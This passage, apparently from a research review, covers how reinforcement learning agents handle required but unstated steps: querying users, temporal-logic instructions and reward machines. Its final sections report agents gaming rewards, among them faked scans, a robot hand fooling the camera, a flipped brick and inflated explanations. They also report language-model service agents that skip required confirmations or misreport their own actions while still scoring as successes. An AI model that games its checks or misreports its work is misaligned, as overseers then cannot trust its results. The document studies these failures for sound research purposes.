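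Only 68.1 percent of participants' answers to the questions matched the best way to carry out the task, and almost everyone was wrong about loading the coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues take this as a sign that users' assumptions differ from the robot's, as the method requires. But the method also assumes that users recognize the steps they want and answer correctly. A robot that asks only one question can't check the answer against another, so a single mistake can send it down the wrong route or make it give up a task it could have done.

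### Steps that are not bottlenecks

The method finds a step only if the user believes it is unavoidable. Suppose the tourist knows of a ring road around the center but considers it far too long. The center is then no longer a bottleneck in the tourist's model, although the tourist still expects to walk through it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's work on mismatched expectations covers this case. The agent computes the policies that are optimal for the user's reward in the user's model. States that all of these policies visit become candidates to visit, and states that none of them visit become candidates to avoid. The center is a candidate to visit if every shortest route crosses it. If the agent cannot satisfy both lists, it asks about the states in conflict. Unlike Tulli and colleagues' method, theirs requires the agent to know the user's model exactly.

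In tests on grids of up to 144 states, the method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. An earlier questioning method solved none of the problems within half an hour. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true reward and can't ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

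Neither method helps with the manager who knows about the bypass but forgets to mention the scan. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method would even list the scanner as a place to avoid, because no optimal route in this manager's model includes it. Since the robot can avoid the scanner, it would never ask.

An example from the manager could fill this gap. In *Goal Alignment*, the user supplies a plan as well as a goal. The agent works out which facts would be true at the end of the plan, according to the user's model, and treats each as something the user may want. In the tea example, the user's plan has the robot climb a ladder to fetch good leaves. The robot can't climb, but it can conclude that the user may care about the quality of the leaves and find another way to get good ones.

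If the robot can't make all the facts true, it estimates how likely the user is to want each fact f:

p(f) ∝ e^(−β|C − C_f|)

C is the length of the user's plan, and C_f is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. β sets how closely the method assumes people follow the shortest plan. Suppose the forgetful manager writes out the 16-step delivery with a scan. The shortest plan that includes a scan also has 16 steps, so wanting a scan would explain the plan's full length, and "parcel scanned" gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. The shortest plan in which the robot holds the key has only 10 steps, so wanting the robot to hold the key would leave six steps unexplained. With β = 1, "robot holds the key" gets a weight of e⁻⁶, or about 0.002.

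Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot could make every fact in the user's expected final state true and asked no questions. In the other 12, it asked an average of between 2.6 and 29.3 questions per problem. The method saved few questions in block-stacking problems, and in one of them the robot asked an average of 6.4 of the 7 possible questions.

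### How many user models to consider

Tulli and colleagues consider their set of possible user models a weak assumption because it may contain every model that the states can express. But for almost any street corner, one can invent a city where every route to the museum passes it. With the full set, nearly every state would therefore be a candidate that the robot had to visit or ask about. To keep the number of questions low, someone has to narrow the set, which requires knowing something about the mistakes users make.

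If the set is too narrow, the robot may not ask. A depot robot that hasn't considered that the door might check for scans has no reason to think scanning could be a required step. The same can happen if an agent's states leave out the relevant fact. A hospital agent whose states don't record patients' permission can't ask whether getting permission is a required step.

### Language models that infer or ask

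Language models encode a lot of information about what people usually expect, so they might find candidate steps without an explicit set of user models. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one task, a user wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague while listening to a podcast. The agent has to switch the sound to mono, or each listener will hear only one channel. The agents couldn't ask questions, but they could find what they needed by checking the phone's settings.

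The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3 percent of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, and the figure understates how often such models succeed on ordinary requests because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Models often failed because they acted without first checking settings or calendars that would have revealed the requirement.

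*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applied the goal-alignment problem to language models. It used 500 planning problems in which the robot had only some of the user's goals and the user had false beliefs about the starting situation. Each model saw the robot's and the user's versions of the problem, along with the user's plan, and had to name all the user's goals. No model asked a question unless told to, but the instructions called for a direct answer. In a second experiment, the models wrote questions, and another language model, given the goals, answered in the user's place.

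The table shows how often two models named every goal without adding a false one, with the same wording of the final request.

| Problem type | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Preparing snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driving deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
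| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped both models with the blocks, but it made Qwen worse at everything else. Both models added false goals more often after asking. The share of answers with false goals rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. The simulated user partly caused this, because it sometimes gave incorrect information or repeated the question. At other times it listed the goals outright, which made the task too easy. These were open-weight models with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may use the answers better. Still, the results show that the assumption that the user answers correctly matters as much as the choice of questions.

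Asking more questions can also reduce success. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about incomplete software requests, favoring questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 percent with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Success often leveled off or fell as the number of questions increased, because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's information.

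An agent may also find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to choose a supplier without knowing the delivery deadline. It can ask, search documents that may contain the deadline, or first do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, such as calculating each supplier's total cost. Similarly, a depot robot could check the manual for a scanning rule before interrupting the manager.

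Sikes and Sreedharan also mention avoiding questions altogether by changing the environment so that the agent's behavior matches what the user expects. In the depot, this could mean refitting the lock that once checked for a scan. The manager's belief would then be true, and the agent would again have to scan, so an outcome reward could teach that step. But someone would first have to notice that the lock had changed.

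## The view that required steps should be stated at deployment

Depot operators may know exactly which steps they want, but want different ones for different parcels. One customer may ask for a scan, another for a scan and a photograph, and a third for neither. With five optional steps, there are 32 possible sets of steps, or 326 possible sequences if order matters. The operators could hardly design a reward and train a robot for each. They could instead train one robot in the individual skills and, with each parcel, tell it which steps to perform.

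### Changing and stable requirements

Stating required steps at deployment can save a lot of time. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow instructions in a simulated warehouse, which took about three hours. Converting a new instruction into a form the agent could follow then took less than half a second, with no further training.

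Qian and colleagues argue that designing rewards before deployment suits fairly stable requirements, because people can spread the design effort over many uses of the agent. They acknowledge that this effort grows in proportion to the number of distinct behaviors people want, which is one reason they have a language model write the rewards, but each new reward still requires new training.

A depot that scans every parcel has one requirement that doesn't change. A reward machine would encode it, so nobody would have to repeat it at deployment. Instructions at deployment make more sense when the required steps vary by customer or change from month to month.

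### Policies that take a goal as an input

An ordinary policy π(a | s) chooses an action a based only on the state s. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes a goal g as input, so from the same place, a robot can drive to the scanner given one goal and to the delivery room given another. In training, the designer can set a different goal for each run and reward the agent for reaching it. After training, a person or a higher-level program supplies the goals one after another.

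Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, prefer a single policy to options that each need a separate one, because what the agent learns about steering toward one goal also helps it reach others. In their method, an expert describes the environment in simplified form, for example as a grid with a key and a locked door. A planner finds the shortest path through the grid, gives the policy the next point on that path as a goal, and replans if the agent strays.

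Jewett and Saisubramanian suggest that experts can also use the simplified model to express preferences that the task reward omits, but their training method makes this unreliable. It rewards the agent for completing the task and adds potential-based shaping for progress through the plan. Since this shaping doesn't change which policy is best, they can prove that a learning algorithm that converges will end up with an optimal policy for the task reward, even if the expert's model is inaccurate.

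If an expert put the scan into the plan but the task reward covered only delivery, a fully trained robot would still skip the scan. To make the robot scan on request, the designer has to reward it in training for reaching whichever goal it receives.

### Policy sketches

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave their agents much less information about each step. A policy sketch is an ordered list of subtask names, such as getting wood and then using a workbench. The names come without definitions, and completing a subtask earns no reward.

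Each name has its own neural network, called a subpolicy. The subpolicy chooses actions until it selects a special STOP action, which passes control to the next subpolicy on the list. Tasks whose sketches contain the same name share a subpolicy, and training adjusts it to increase the final reward in all of them. A subpolicy shared by the tasks of making planks and making sticks therefore learns to get wood, which both tasks need. Training begins with short sketches, since an untrained agent would almost never complete four or five subtasks by chance.

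In a two-dimensional crafting game, these agents completed 89 percent of the tasks they had trained on. When Andreas and colleagues gave them sketches for two new four-step tasks, they completed 77 percent without further training. A single network that received the whole sketch as input completed 49 percent of the training tasks and 1 percent of the new ones.

The agents learned what "get wood" meant because they couldn't make planks without wood. If every training task in the depot rewarded only delivery, the robot would have no similar way to learn what "scan" meant, and it could run through its whole sketch without scanning anything. It would learn to scan only if the reward in some training tasks depended on scanning.

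### "Scan, then deliver" in temporal logic

Designers can reward an agent for following instructions only if they can tell whether it has followed them. Linear temporal logic (LTL) gives instructions a precise meaning. Its formulas refer to events that are true or false at each time step. F p means that p is true eventually, and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen at some point. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the depot's instruction is

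¬delivered U (scanned ∧ F delivered)

The robot must not deliver the parcel before scanning it, and must deliver it afterward. A standard algorithm converts the formula for this instruction into an automaton that tracks completed steps, much like a reward machine. The robot's current subgoal is the next transition toward completion, and it must avoid any transition that would break the instruction.

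| Time steps | Automaton state | Reach | Avoid | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | q₀ (not scanned) | Scan | Delivery | Drives to the scanner and scans the parcel |
| 7–16 | q₁ (scanned) | Delivery | Nothing | Fetches the key and delivers the parcel |

On the sixth time step, a detector registers the scan and the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁. The policy now receives delivery as its subgoal. The formula doesn't include the key, but a robot that has learned to make deliveries can get through the locked door. If the operators also want the parcel weighed, they write a longer formula and keep the same policy.

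The robot still needs a reward during training. Jackermeier and colleagues gave their agents random sequences of subgoals, with a reward of 1 for completing a whole sequence and −1 for doing something the current subgoal ruled out. If a sequence included a scan, the robot would have to do the scan to earn the reward of 1. The designer rewards the robot for following instructions in general, so no one has to decide in advance which parcels need a scan.

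*Jaxolotl* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, includes six methods for training agents to follow LTL instructions. Some give the policy the entire formula or a sequence of subgoals, while others give it only the current subgoal.

### When one subgoal gets in the way of the next

A policy given only its current subgoal can reach it in a way that makes the next one harder to reach. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue one. The blue ball is behind a locked door, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. A short-sighted robot goes straight to the red ball and later has to come back for the key, while one that plans ahead picks up the key before leaving the room.

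In the earlier example of a depot with a second scanner beside the key, this short-sightedness delayed the robot by only two time steps. But if the nearest scanner were behind a one-way gate, with the key on the other side, the robot could scan the parcel and then never deliver it.

Xu and Fekri add a planner that predicts a compressed description of the state after each remaining subtask, which produces a tree of possible continuations. A neural network passes information from the ends of the tree back to the present state. The planner uses this information to choose the next subtask and estimate the return from completing the rest of the task. The low-level policy also receives this estimate, which encourages it to carry out the current subtask in a way that helps with later ones.

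Jackermeier and colleagues' method, StructLTL, instead gives the policy a full sequence of remaining subgoals. It searches the automaton for all the ways to complete the instruction and writes each as a sequence of short logical conditions to reach and avoid. A value function learned in training estimates which sequence is most likely to succeed from the current state:

ζ\* = argmax V(s, ζ)

Here ζ is a sequence of conditions, and StructLTL picks the sequence with the highest value V. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. The policy depends mostly on the current step but also on later ones. Each step gets a score for its relevance to the current one, and StructLTL subtracts m(i − 1) from the score of step i, where m is a fixed number, so distant steps usually have less influence.

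### Tests on unseen instructions

Jackermeier and colleagues tested StructLTL in two simulated environments. In one, a robot drives among colored zones, and all the green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the other, the warehouse, an agent carries crates and vases between regions. The agents trained on sequences of at most two subgoals to reach. They then received 18 new instructions, many of them longer than the training sequences, that they could complete in a limited time. StructLTL's success rate was above 90 percent on 15 of the 18, and its lowest was 80 percent.

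Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, had argued for the opposite approach. A policy that learns from short sequences may do badly on longer ones, whereas a policy that sees only one subgoal never faces an unfamiliar sequence. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also treats anything the robot must avoid as a strict constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from its reward. A function h(s) is above 0 in forbidden states and at most 0 elsewhere, and a second value function estimates the worst violation ahead:

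V_h(s) = max h(sₜ)

The maximum is over the states sₜ that the policy will visit from s onward. Training aims to maximize reward among policies that keep V_h at or below 0, wherever that is possible. For the depot's instruction, this would rule out delivering early to save time.

On 16 unseen instructions, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of runs and broke the instruction in at most 2 percent. The rate of broken instructions matters for required steps because a robot that breaks the instruction delivers a parcel without a scan, whereas running out of time leaves the parcel undelivered.

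Jackermeier and colleagues compared the two methods directly. The table shows some of their results, with the instructions put into words.

| Environment | Instruction | StructLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones | Visit red, but not before green, and visit yellow after green | 93% | 92% |
| Zones | Visit purple and green in any order | 95% | 51% |
| Zones | Visit purple or red, then green | 95% | 49% |
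| Warehouse | Put a crate in region B without setting it down on the way | 95% | 6% |
| Warehouse | Carry nothing until region A, then visit the door and region B | 80% | 93% |

The instruction not to visit red before green has the same form as "do not deliver before scanning", and both methods followed it well. GenZ-LTL also needed fewer time steps. It had trouble when visiting purple made the green zones disappear, so that the robot had to visit green first. It succeeded about half the time, as one would expect from a robot that picks its first zone without considering the next.

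The warehouse results are less informative about short-sightedness. GenZ-LTL normally simplifies the robot's sensor readings to show only what the robot should reach and avoid. This doesn't work in the warehouse, so Jackermeier and colleagues had to test a version without the simplification.

The evidence favors giving the policy the whole sequence when one step can block another, but giving it one subgoal at a time can work just as well when the steps don't interfere.

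GenZ-LTL also responds usefully when a subgoal turns out to be impossible. If the robot spends considerably longer on a subgoal than any took at the end of training, it switches to an alternative that the instruction allows, or reports failure if none is left. Suppose the depot's instruction allowed either a scan or a manual inspection before delivery. If the scanner were broken, the robot would eventually take the parcel for inspection, and the ban on early delivery would still apply throughout. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may report failure when a different order of subgoals would have worked.

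### Language models that direct robots

Most people would rather give instructions in ordinary language than write LTL. In *STeP* (2026), a high-level component translates a person's instruction for a robot into signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL, and divides it into ordered subtasks. Requirements that apply to several stages, such as safety constraints, carry over from one subtask to the next. The system tracks which requirements the robot has met and revises the plan accordingly.

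*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives the formula directly to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a task description. The formula can specify time limits as well as the order of events. The model predicts a short series of actions, the robot carries out some of them, and then the model predicts again from new images.

A system that names subtasks one by one must detect when each is complete. In policy sketches, each subpolicy determines when it ends, so it can end too early. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses separate detectors instead. A large general-purpose model writes a reward machine, a plain-language instruction for each of the machine's states, and short programs that detect the relevant events. The machine moves to its next state only when one of these programs detects the right event.

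A vision-language model could also judge progress from camera images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tested this on recordings of real robots handling objects. On one of five tasks, the vision-language model did about as well as a monitor based on temporal logic, but it was much less reliable overall, especially when different phases of a task looked alike. A parcel under a scanner can look the same before and after a successful scan, so a depot should check the scanner's signal as well as the camera.

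Translation can also introduce errors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner will faithfully pursue the wrong task if the system translates an instruction into the wrong formula. For example, a language model might translate "scan the parcel and deliver it" as

F scanned ∧ F delivered

This formula requires both events but allows either order. If the delivery room also had a scanner, the robot could hand over the parcel first and scan it afterward.

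*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system that plans directly from the translated formula. The system guarantees that a plan is correct only relative to the translation, the objects it matched to the user's words, and its model of the robot's actions. A person can check whether the translation and the matched objects express what the user meant.

### Skills, detectors and complete instructions

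The instructions in these tests were new, but the events in them were familiar from training. A robot that has never learned to weigh a parcel still can't do it when a formula requires it. Agents can sometimes handle new combinations of familiar events, however. In a separate test, Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on conditions that combined at most two events, such as carrying a crate while in region A. It then succeeded in 77 to 97 percent of runs on instructions that required three events at once.

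Every event also needs a detector, as in a reward machine. Jackermeier and colleagues assume the agent has a function that correctly reports which events are true, and list learning one as future work. Even simple events can be hard to define exactly. In Jewett and Saisubramanian's simulations, an agent could slip through a partly open door before the door counted as open in the expert's model.

Finally, someone has to remember to name the step. Guo and colleagues note that their method makes users responsible for writing good specifications. Automatic translation can fill in some of what they leave out. For example, the prompt in *RM-VLM* (2026) instructs a language model to add a separate transition for any precondition stated in the description of the environment. Given an instruction to deliver a parcel, such a system could add the key, but this rule would not lead it to add the scan.

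Operators could reduce the risk of forgetting by automatically attaching "no delivery before a scan" to every instruction. They would then have to think of the scan only once, as when designing a reward. But this would not help the manager who believes the door checks for a scan, and whose instruction would simply be "F delivered".

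## Whether trained agents skip or fake unrewarded steps

Operators who tell a robot to scan every parcel, or reward it for scanning, still need to know whether it does. They usually rely on a proxy, such as an entry in the depot's log. A robot that learns from reward will learn the easiest way to produce that entry, which may not be to scan the parcel.

Suppose the depot uses the reward machine described earlier, which gives a reward of 1 for a delivery only after a scan. Its labeling function registers a scan whenever a new entry appears in the log, and the log doesn't record which parcel the entry belongs to. A real scan takes 6 time steps. The robot can also pass an old barcode under a handheld scanner when it is next to the key, and this takes 2 time steps.

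| What the robot does | Time steps to delivery | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the scan | 10 | 0 |
| Scans an old barcode | 12 | 0.99¹¹ = 0.895 |
| Scans the parcel | 16 | 0.99¹⁵ = 0.860 |

Under the original reward, the best policy was to skip the scan. With this reward, it is to fake the scan, because the reward depends on a sign of the scan that is easier to produce than the scan itself.

Inspections can remove the incentive to fake. If an inspector catches a fraction q of the fakes and cancels their reward, faking returns (1 − q) × 0.895, which is less than the 0.860 from a real scan once q is above about 0.04, or 1 fake in 25. The agent gains most from faking slow and difficult steps, so deterring those fakes requires catching more of them. If a real scan took 60 time steps longer than a fake one, the inspector would have to catch more than 45 percent.

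These calculations describe the best possible policy, but a trained robot might never discover the old barcode. Only experiments can show how often trained agents skip or fake steps.

### Completion tests inside a hierarchy

Every subtask in a hierarchy needs a rule for when it is complete, and this rule also depends on some sign of completion. In the usual arrangement, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) describes it, the high level chooses a new subgoal when the low level has come close enough to the current one or has used up a fixed number of actions.

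In *MGHRL* (2019), which uses simulated robot arms, a subgoal counts as reached when the gripper is within a set distance of it. The low-level policy receives a reward of 0 if it has reached the subgoal and −1 otherwise. Success or failure at the whole task does not affect this reward.

With a similar test in the depot, the robot could complete the scanning subtask by just holding the parcel near the scanner. The low level would earn its pseudo-reward and a high level that is rewarded for deliveries would lose no reward, so training would not correct the behavior at either level.

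The same test would turn out differently for the key. A robot that only held its gripper near the key would complete the subtask, but the door would stay locked and the high level would receive no reward. An agent that fakes a forced step eventually loses its outcome reward, but one that fakes a wanted step may still receive it.

### Early cases from games and robots

Discussions of agents that exploit their rewards often cite three older cases, but only two of them involve a faked step.

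In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using one recorded human game that scored 71,500 points. The agent first practiced from a point near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the human's score from there, training moved the starting point further back. The finished agent scored 74,500. Partway through the game, a key reappeared after enough time had passed, and the agent used it to take a different route from the human's.

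People often describe this as exploiting a flaw in the game's emulator, while Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game they had not known about. Either way, the agent did have the key. It found an unexpected way to carry out a forced step, so it did not skip or fake the step.

In the second case, the agent clearly faked the step. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with a reward learned from people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The completion test was people's judgment from a single camera angle.

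In the same year, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, which they expected to rise only if the arm lifted the brick. The arm instead raised that face by flipping the brick over.

None of these agents was hierarchical. Popov and colleagues rewarded stages such as grasping and stacking separately, but a single policy learned them all. The hand and brick examples show that training can produce faked steps, but not how often, because researchers are more likely to report a surprising failure than an ordinary success.

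### Detectors that give credit too easily

Experiments with deliberately or naturally unreliable detectors give a better idea of the risk. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow written walkthroughs of three games, including Montezuma's Revenge. A vision-language model rewarded the agent for behavior similar to the current instruction.

The rewards often went to the wrong behavior. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to take the key and leave, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs. Similarity scores also stayed high when the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and cut off part of them or put two steps in the wrong order. A reward like this could credit an agent for picking up a tool without repairing the machine, or for starting maintenance before switching the machine off.

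Averaged over the three games, agents trained with two versions of this reward scored 49 and 41 percent lower than agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar states. Agents with only the game's own reward scored 28 percent lower than that same group, so agents scored lower with the step rewards than without them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested which errors mattered most by adding two kinds of error to a perfect detector. One version missed some of the completed steps. The other caught every completed step but also gave a small one-time reward at some irrelevant places. The false rewards did more harm than the missed ones, which fits the earlier finding that milestone rewards still worked well when the detector missed half the milestones.

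Their remedy pays only once per instruction, and only when the similarity passes a strict threshold. It also pays less for instructions that the detector credits suspiciously often:

r = max(m − f, 0)

Here m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of recent time steps at which the detector reported that instruction as fulfilled. If the detector reports "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 70 percent of recent time steps, a match earns only 0.3. The new reward improved average scores by 67 percent for one detector and 22 percent for the other, but it lowered scores in one of the three games.

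*VLAW* (2026) made a similar correction. It trains robots using a vision-language model to judge success, and found that the model's yes-or-no answers too often labeled failures as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labeled attempts.

A stricter threshold does not help if the agent can easily produce convincing evidence. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) considers a programming agent that earns a step reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code, with a language model as the judge. The agent can instead run the same test several times. The paper proposes programs that check for such patterns, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These programs can only reduce the reward, so the agent cannot gain reward by satisfying them.

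### An agent that kept digging in the same place

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to a test of subtask completion in a hierarchy. Its agents used reward machines but could not be sure which state the machine was in. In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and bring it to a collection point. It received a reward of 1 for arriving with gold, 0 for arriving without it, and −0.05 for each move. It couldn't see whether it had found gold, so it relied on a detector that gave the probability of gold in each square.

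One common method treats every reading of the detector as new, independent evidence. If the detector gives a worthless square a probability p of containing gold, the robot's estimated chance of having gold after n digs there is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, the estimated chance of finding gold rises from 20 percent after one dig to 89 percent after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging there again changes nothing. Agents that used this method usually ended up digging in the same square repeatedly. A version that accounted for repeated digs giving the same result was much more robust.

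A second task shows that an agent can also avoid observing the evidence. A simulated car has to pass a traffic light but can't see its color when driving in reverse. If the light is usually green, a tracker that always assumes the most likely color will record that the car never ran a red light. Li and colleagues point out that this gives the agent an incentive to back through the intersection instead of waiting. Agents with this tracker failed to learn the task.

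The reward in these tasks was correct, but the agents still lost reward because they relied on a bad estimate of their own progress. To fix this, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the machine's state from everything the agent had seen and done. In the traffic task and a kitchen task, agents with this network did about as well as agents that knew the true state.

These agents had explicit stages, but each had a single policy instead of a high-level policy that calls options. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether option-based or feudal agents fake their subtasks. To test this, researchers would give agents with and without a hierarchy the same task and the same imperfect detector, then compare how often each kind of agent carried out the real step.

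There is some evidence that trained agents skip unrewarded steps. Qian and colleagues' two-level agents seldom followed a required order of subtasks when they were rewarded only for the overall task. The evidence that hierarchy reduces cheating is weaker. Sahoo and Junkin (2025) report in *The Horcrux* that a network divided into a planner, a coordinator and an executor reduced reward hacking by 34 percent, but they tested it on 1,000 samples of chat data, where no agent had to complete a subtask in an environment.

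### Customer-service agents that break the rules and succeed

Much more evidence comes from agents built on language models. *Beyond Task Completion* examines them with Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which checks both the result and how the agent reached it. The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and its instructions contain the company's rules, such as those on refunds and cancellations. The instructions therefore state the required steps, but the benchmark's score depends mostly on the final state of the database.

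The evaluation covered GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 played the customers. GPT-5 then judged the full record of each attempt on several questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the rules?
- Did it describe the rules correctly?
- Did its claims about its own actions match what it had done?
- Did it report data from the records accurately?
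- Did it respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions?

The last item combines two separate checks, so there are six in all. An attempt counts as a clean success only if it reaches the correct final state and passes all six.

| Model | Tasks | Recorded successes | Clean successes | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
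| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of recorded successes therefore included at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but had a lower rate of clean successes. The models did even worse on consistency. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58 percent of the shop tasks, but all four were clean on only 24 percent, the highest such rate of any model.

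### Skipped steps, faked steps and false statements

Only some violations are skipped or faked steps. The evaluation has one code for a missing required check, which is a skipped step, and another for an action the agent claimed but never carried out, which is a faked step. The published counts group these codes with others. The table gives the counts for all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged, some of which had more than one violation.

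| Type of violation | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule, including missing checks | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Misdescribed a rule | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Misreported data | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Claims and actions did not match | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Ignored the customer's wishes or questions | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Of the 178 violations, 50 (28 percent) are in the group that includes skipped checks, and 22 (12 percent) are in the group that includes faked actions. More than half are false statements about rules or data. The groups overlap in meaning, since an invented confirmation number is a false statement and also a sign that no booking took place. Even so, the headline figure of 27 to 78 percent is considerably higher than the rate at which agents skipped or faked a step.

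In one attempt, Kimi clearly skipped a required step. A customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate, and the system rejected it. Kimi then switched to the customer's gift card without asking, although the rules required explicit confirmation. The attempt still earned full marks because the final state matched what the benchmark expected.

In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The benchmark required the agent to look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, and GPT-5 did both.

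These results depend on a language model as the judge, but people confirmed most of the findings they checked. A manual review of the 131 flagged airline successes found that 124 contained real violations. In a separate random sample of 150 findings, people confirmed 89.3 percent. Both reviews covered only violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own attempts and had the lowest rate of violations, which may have been partly because it tended to overlook its own errors.

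The benchmark caused some of the apparent failures. In one airline task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered to book a new flight. The simulated customer agreed, but the same message contained the signal that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The evaluation recorded a mismatch between GPT-5's claims and its actions. The rules allowed the booking, but the benchmark would have scored it as a failure because it would have changed the database. At least 4 of Mistral's 14 mismatches also came from the way conversations ended.

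The evaluation shows that an outcome score can miss many broken rules. It tested finished models and did not vary their training, so it can't establish that training on outcomes caused the models to break those rules.

### Training with an exact score

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did vary the training reward. Their models read a request for access to a computer system, decided whether to allow or block it, and explained which features led to the decision. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Simple rules determined the correct decision, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

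The program looks for minimal sufficient reasons. These are sets of features that settle the decision whatever the other features are, and from which it's impossible to remove any feature without losing that property. It then scores an explanation by its precision P and recall R:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the fraction of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. R is the largest fraction of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is this score minus penalties for long answers and wrong decisions.

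One of the imperfect rewards checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation could always pass by citing more features. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The imperfect reward gives this explanation full marks, but the explanation's precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, for a true score of 0.55. One explanation from late in training cited eight features where three determined the decision.

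The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each reward, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on rule sets it had not trained on.

| What the reward checked | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Whether a language model approved the cited reasons | 0.865 |
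| Only the decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the explanation covered a full reason | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features settled the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

In the run that ended at 0.667, the score under the imperfect reward was 0.940. Someone who saw only that score would have thought the explanations had become excellent, when they had become worse.

Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model already made the right decision in nearly every attempt, so the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward. This training method learns from differences in reward within a group, and 137 of the 150 training steps had none, so the model learned nothing from those steps. The reward did not teach the model to give bad reasons.

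Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each reward would rank the worse of two explanations higher. The reward for the decision alone did so 50.4 percent of the time, which is about chance, and the reward for settling the decision did so 20.8 percent of the time. In their main experiment, such errors did about 2.3 times as much damage when the reward was too generous as when it was too strict. This agrees with the results on false rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the pattern may not hold everywhere, since Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics problems in which rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones.

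Arunkumar and colleagues found much less damage when they repeated the experiment with other software and models. In the original setup, training with the reward for settling the decision ended about 0.22 below training with the exact reward. In ten replications, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and only seven of the gaps were larger than twice their standard error. In one model, the gap grew from 0.017 to 0.087 when the model began training with better explanations. They tested several other possible causes of the smaller gaps, but none accounted for the difference.

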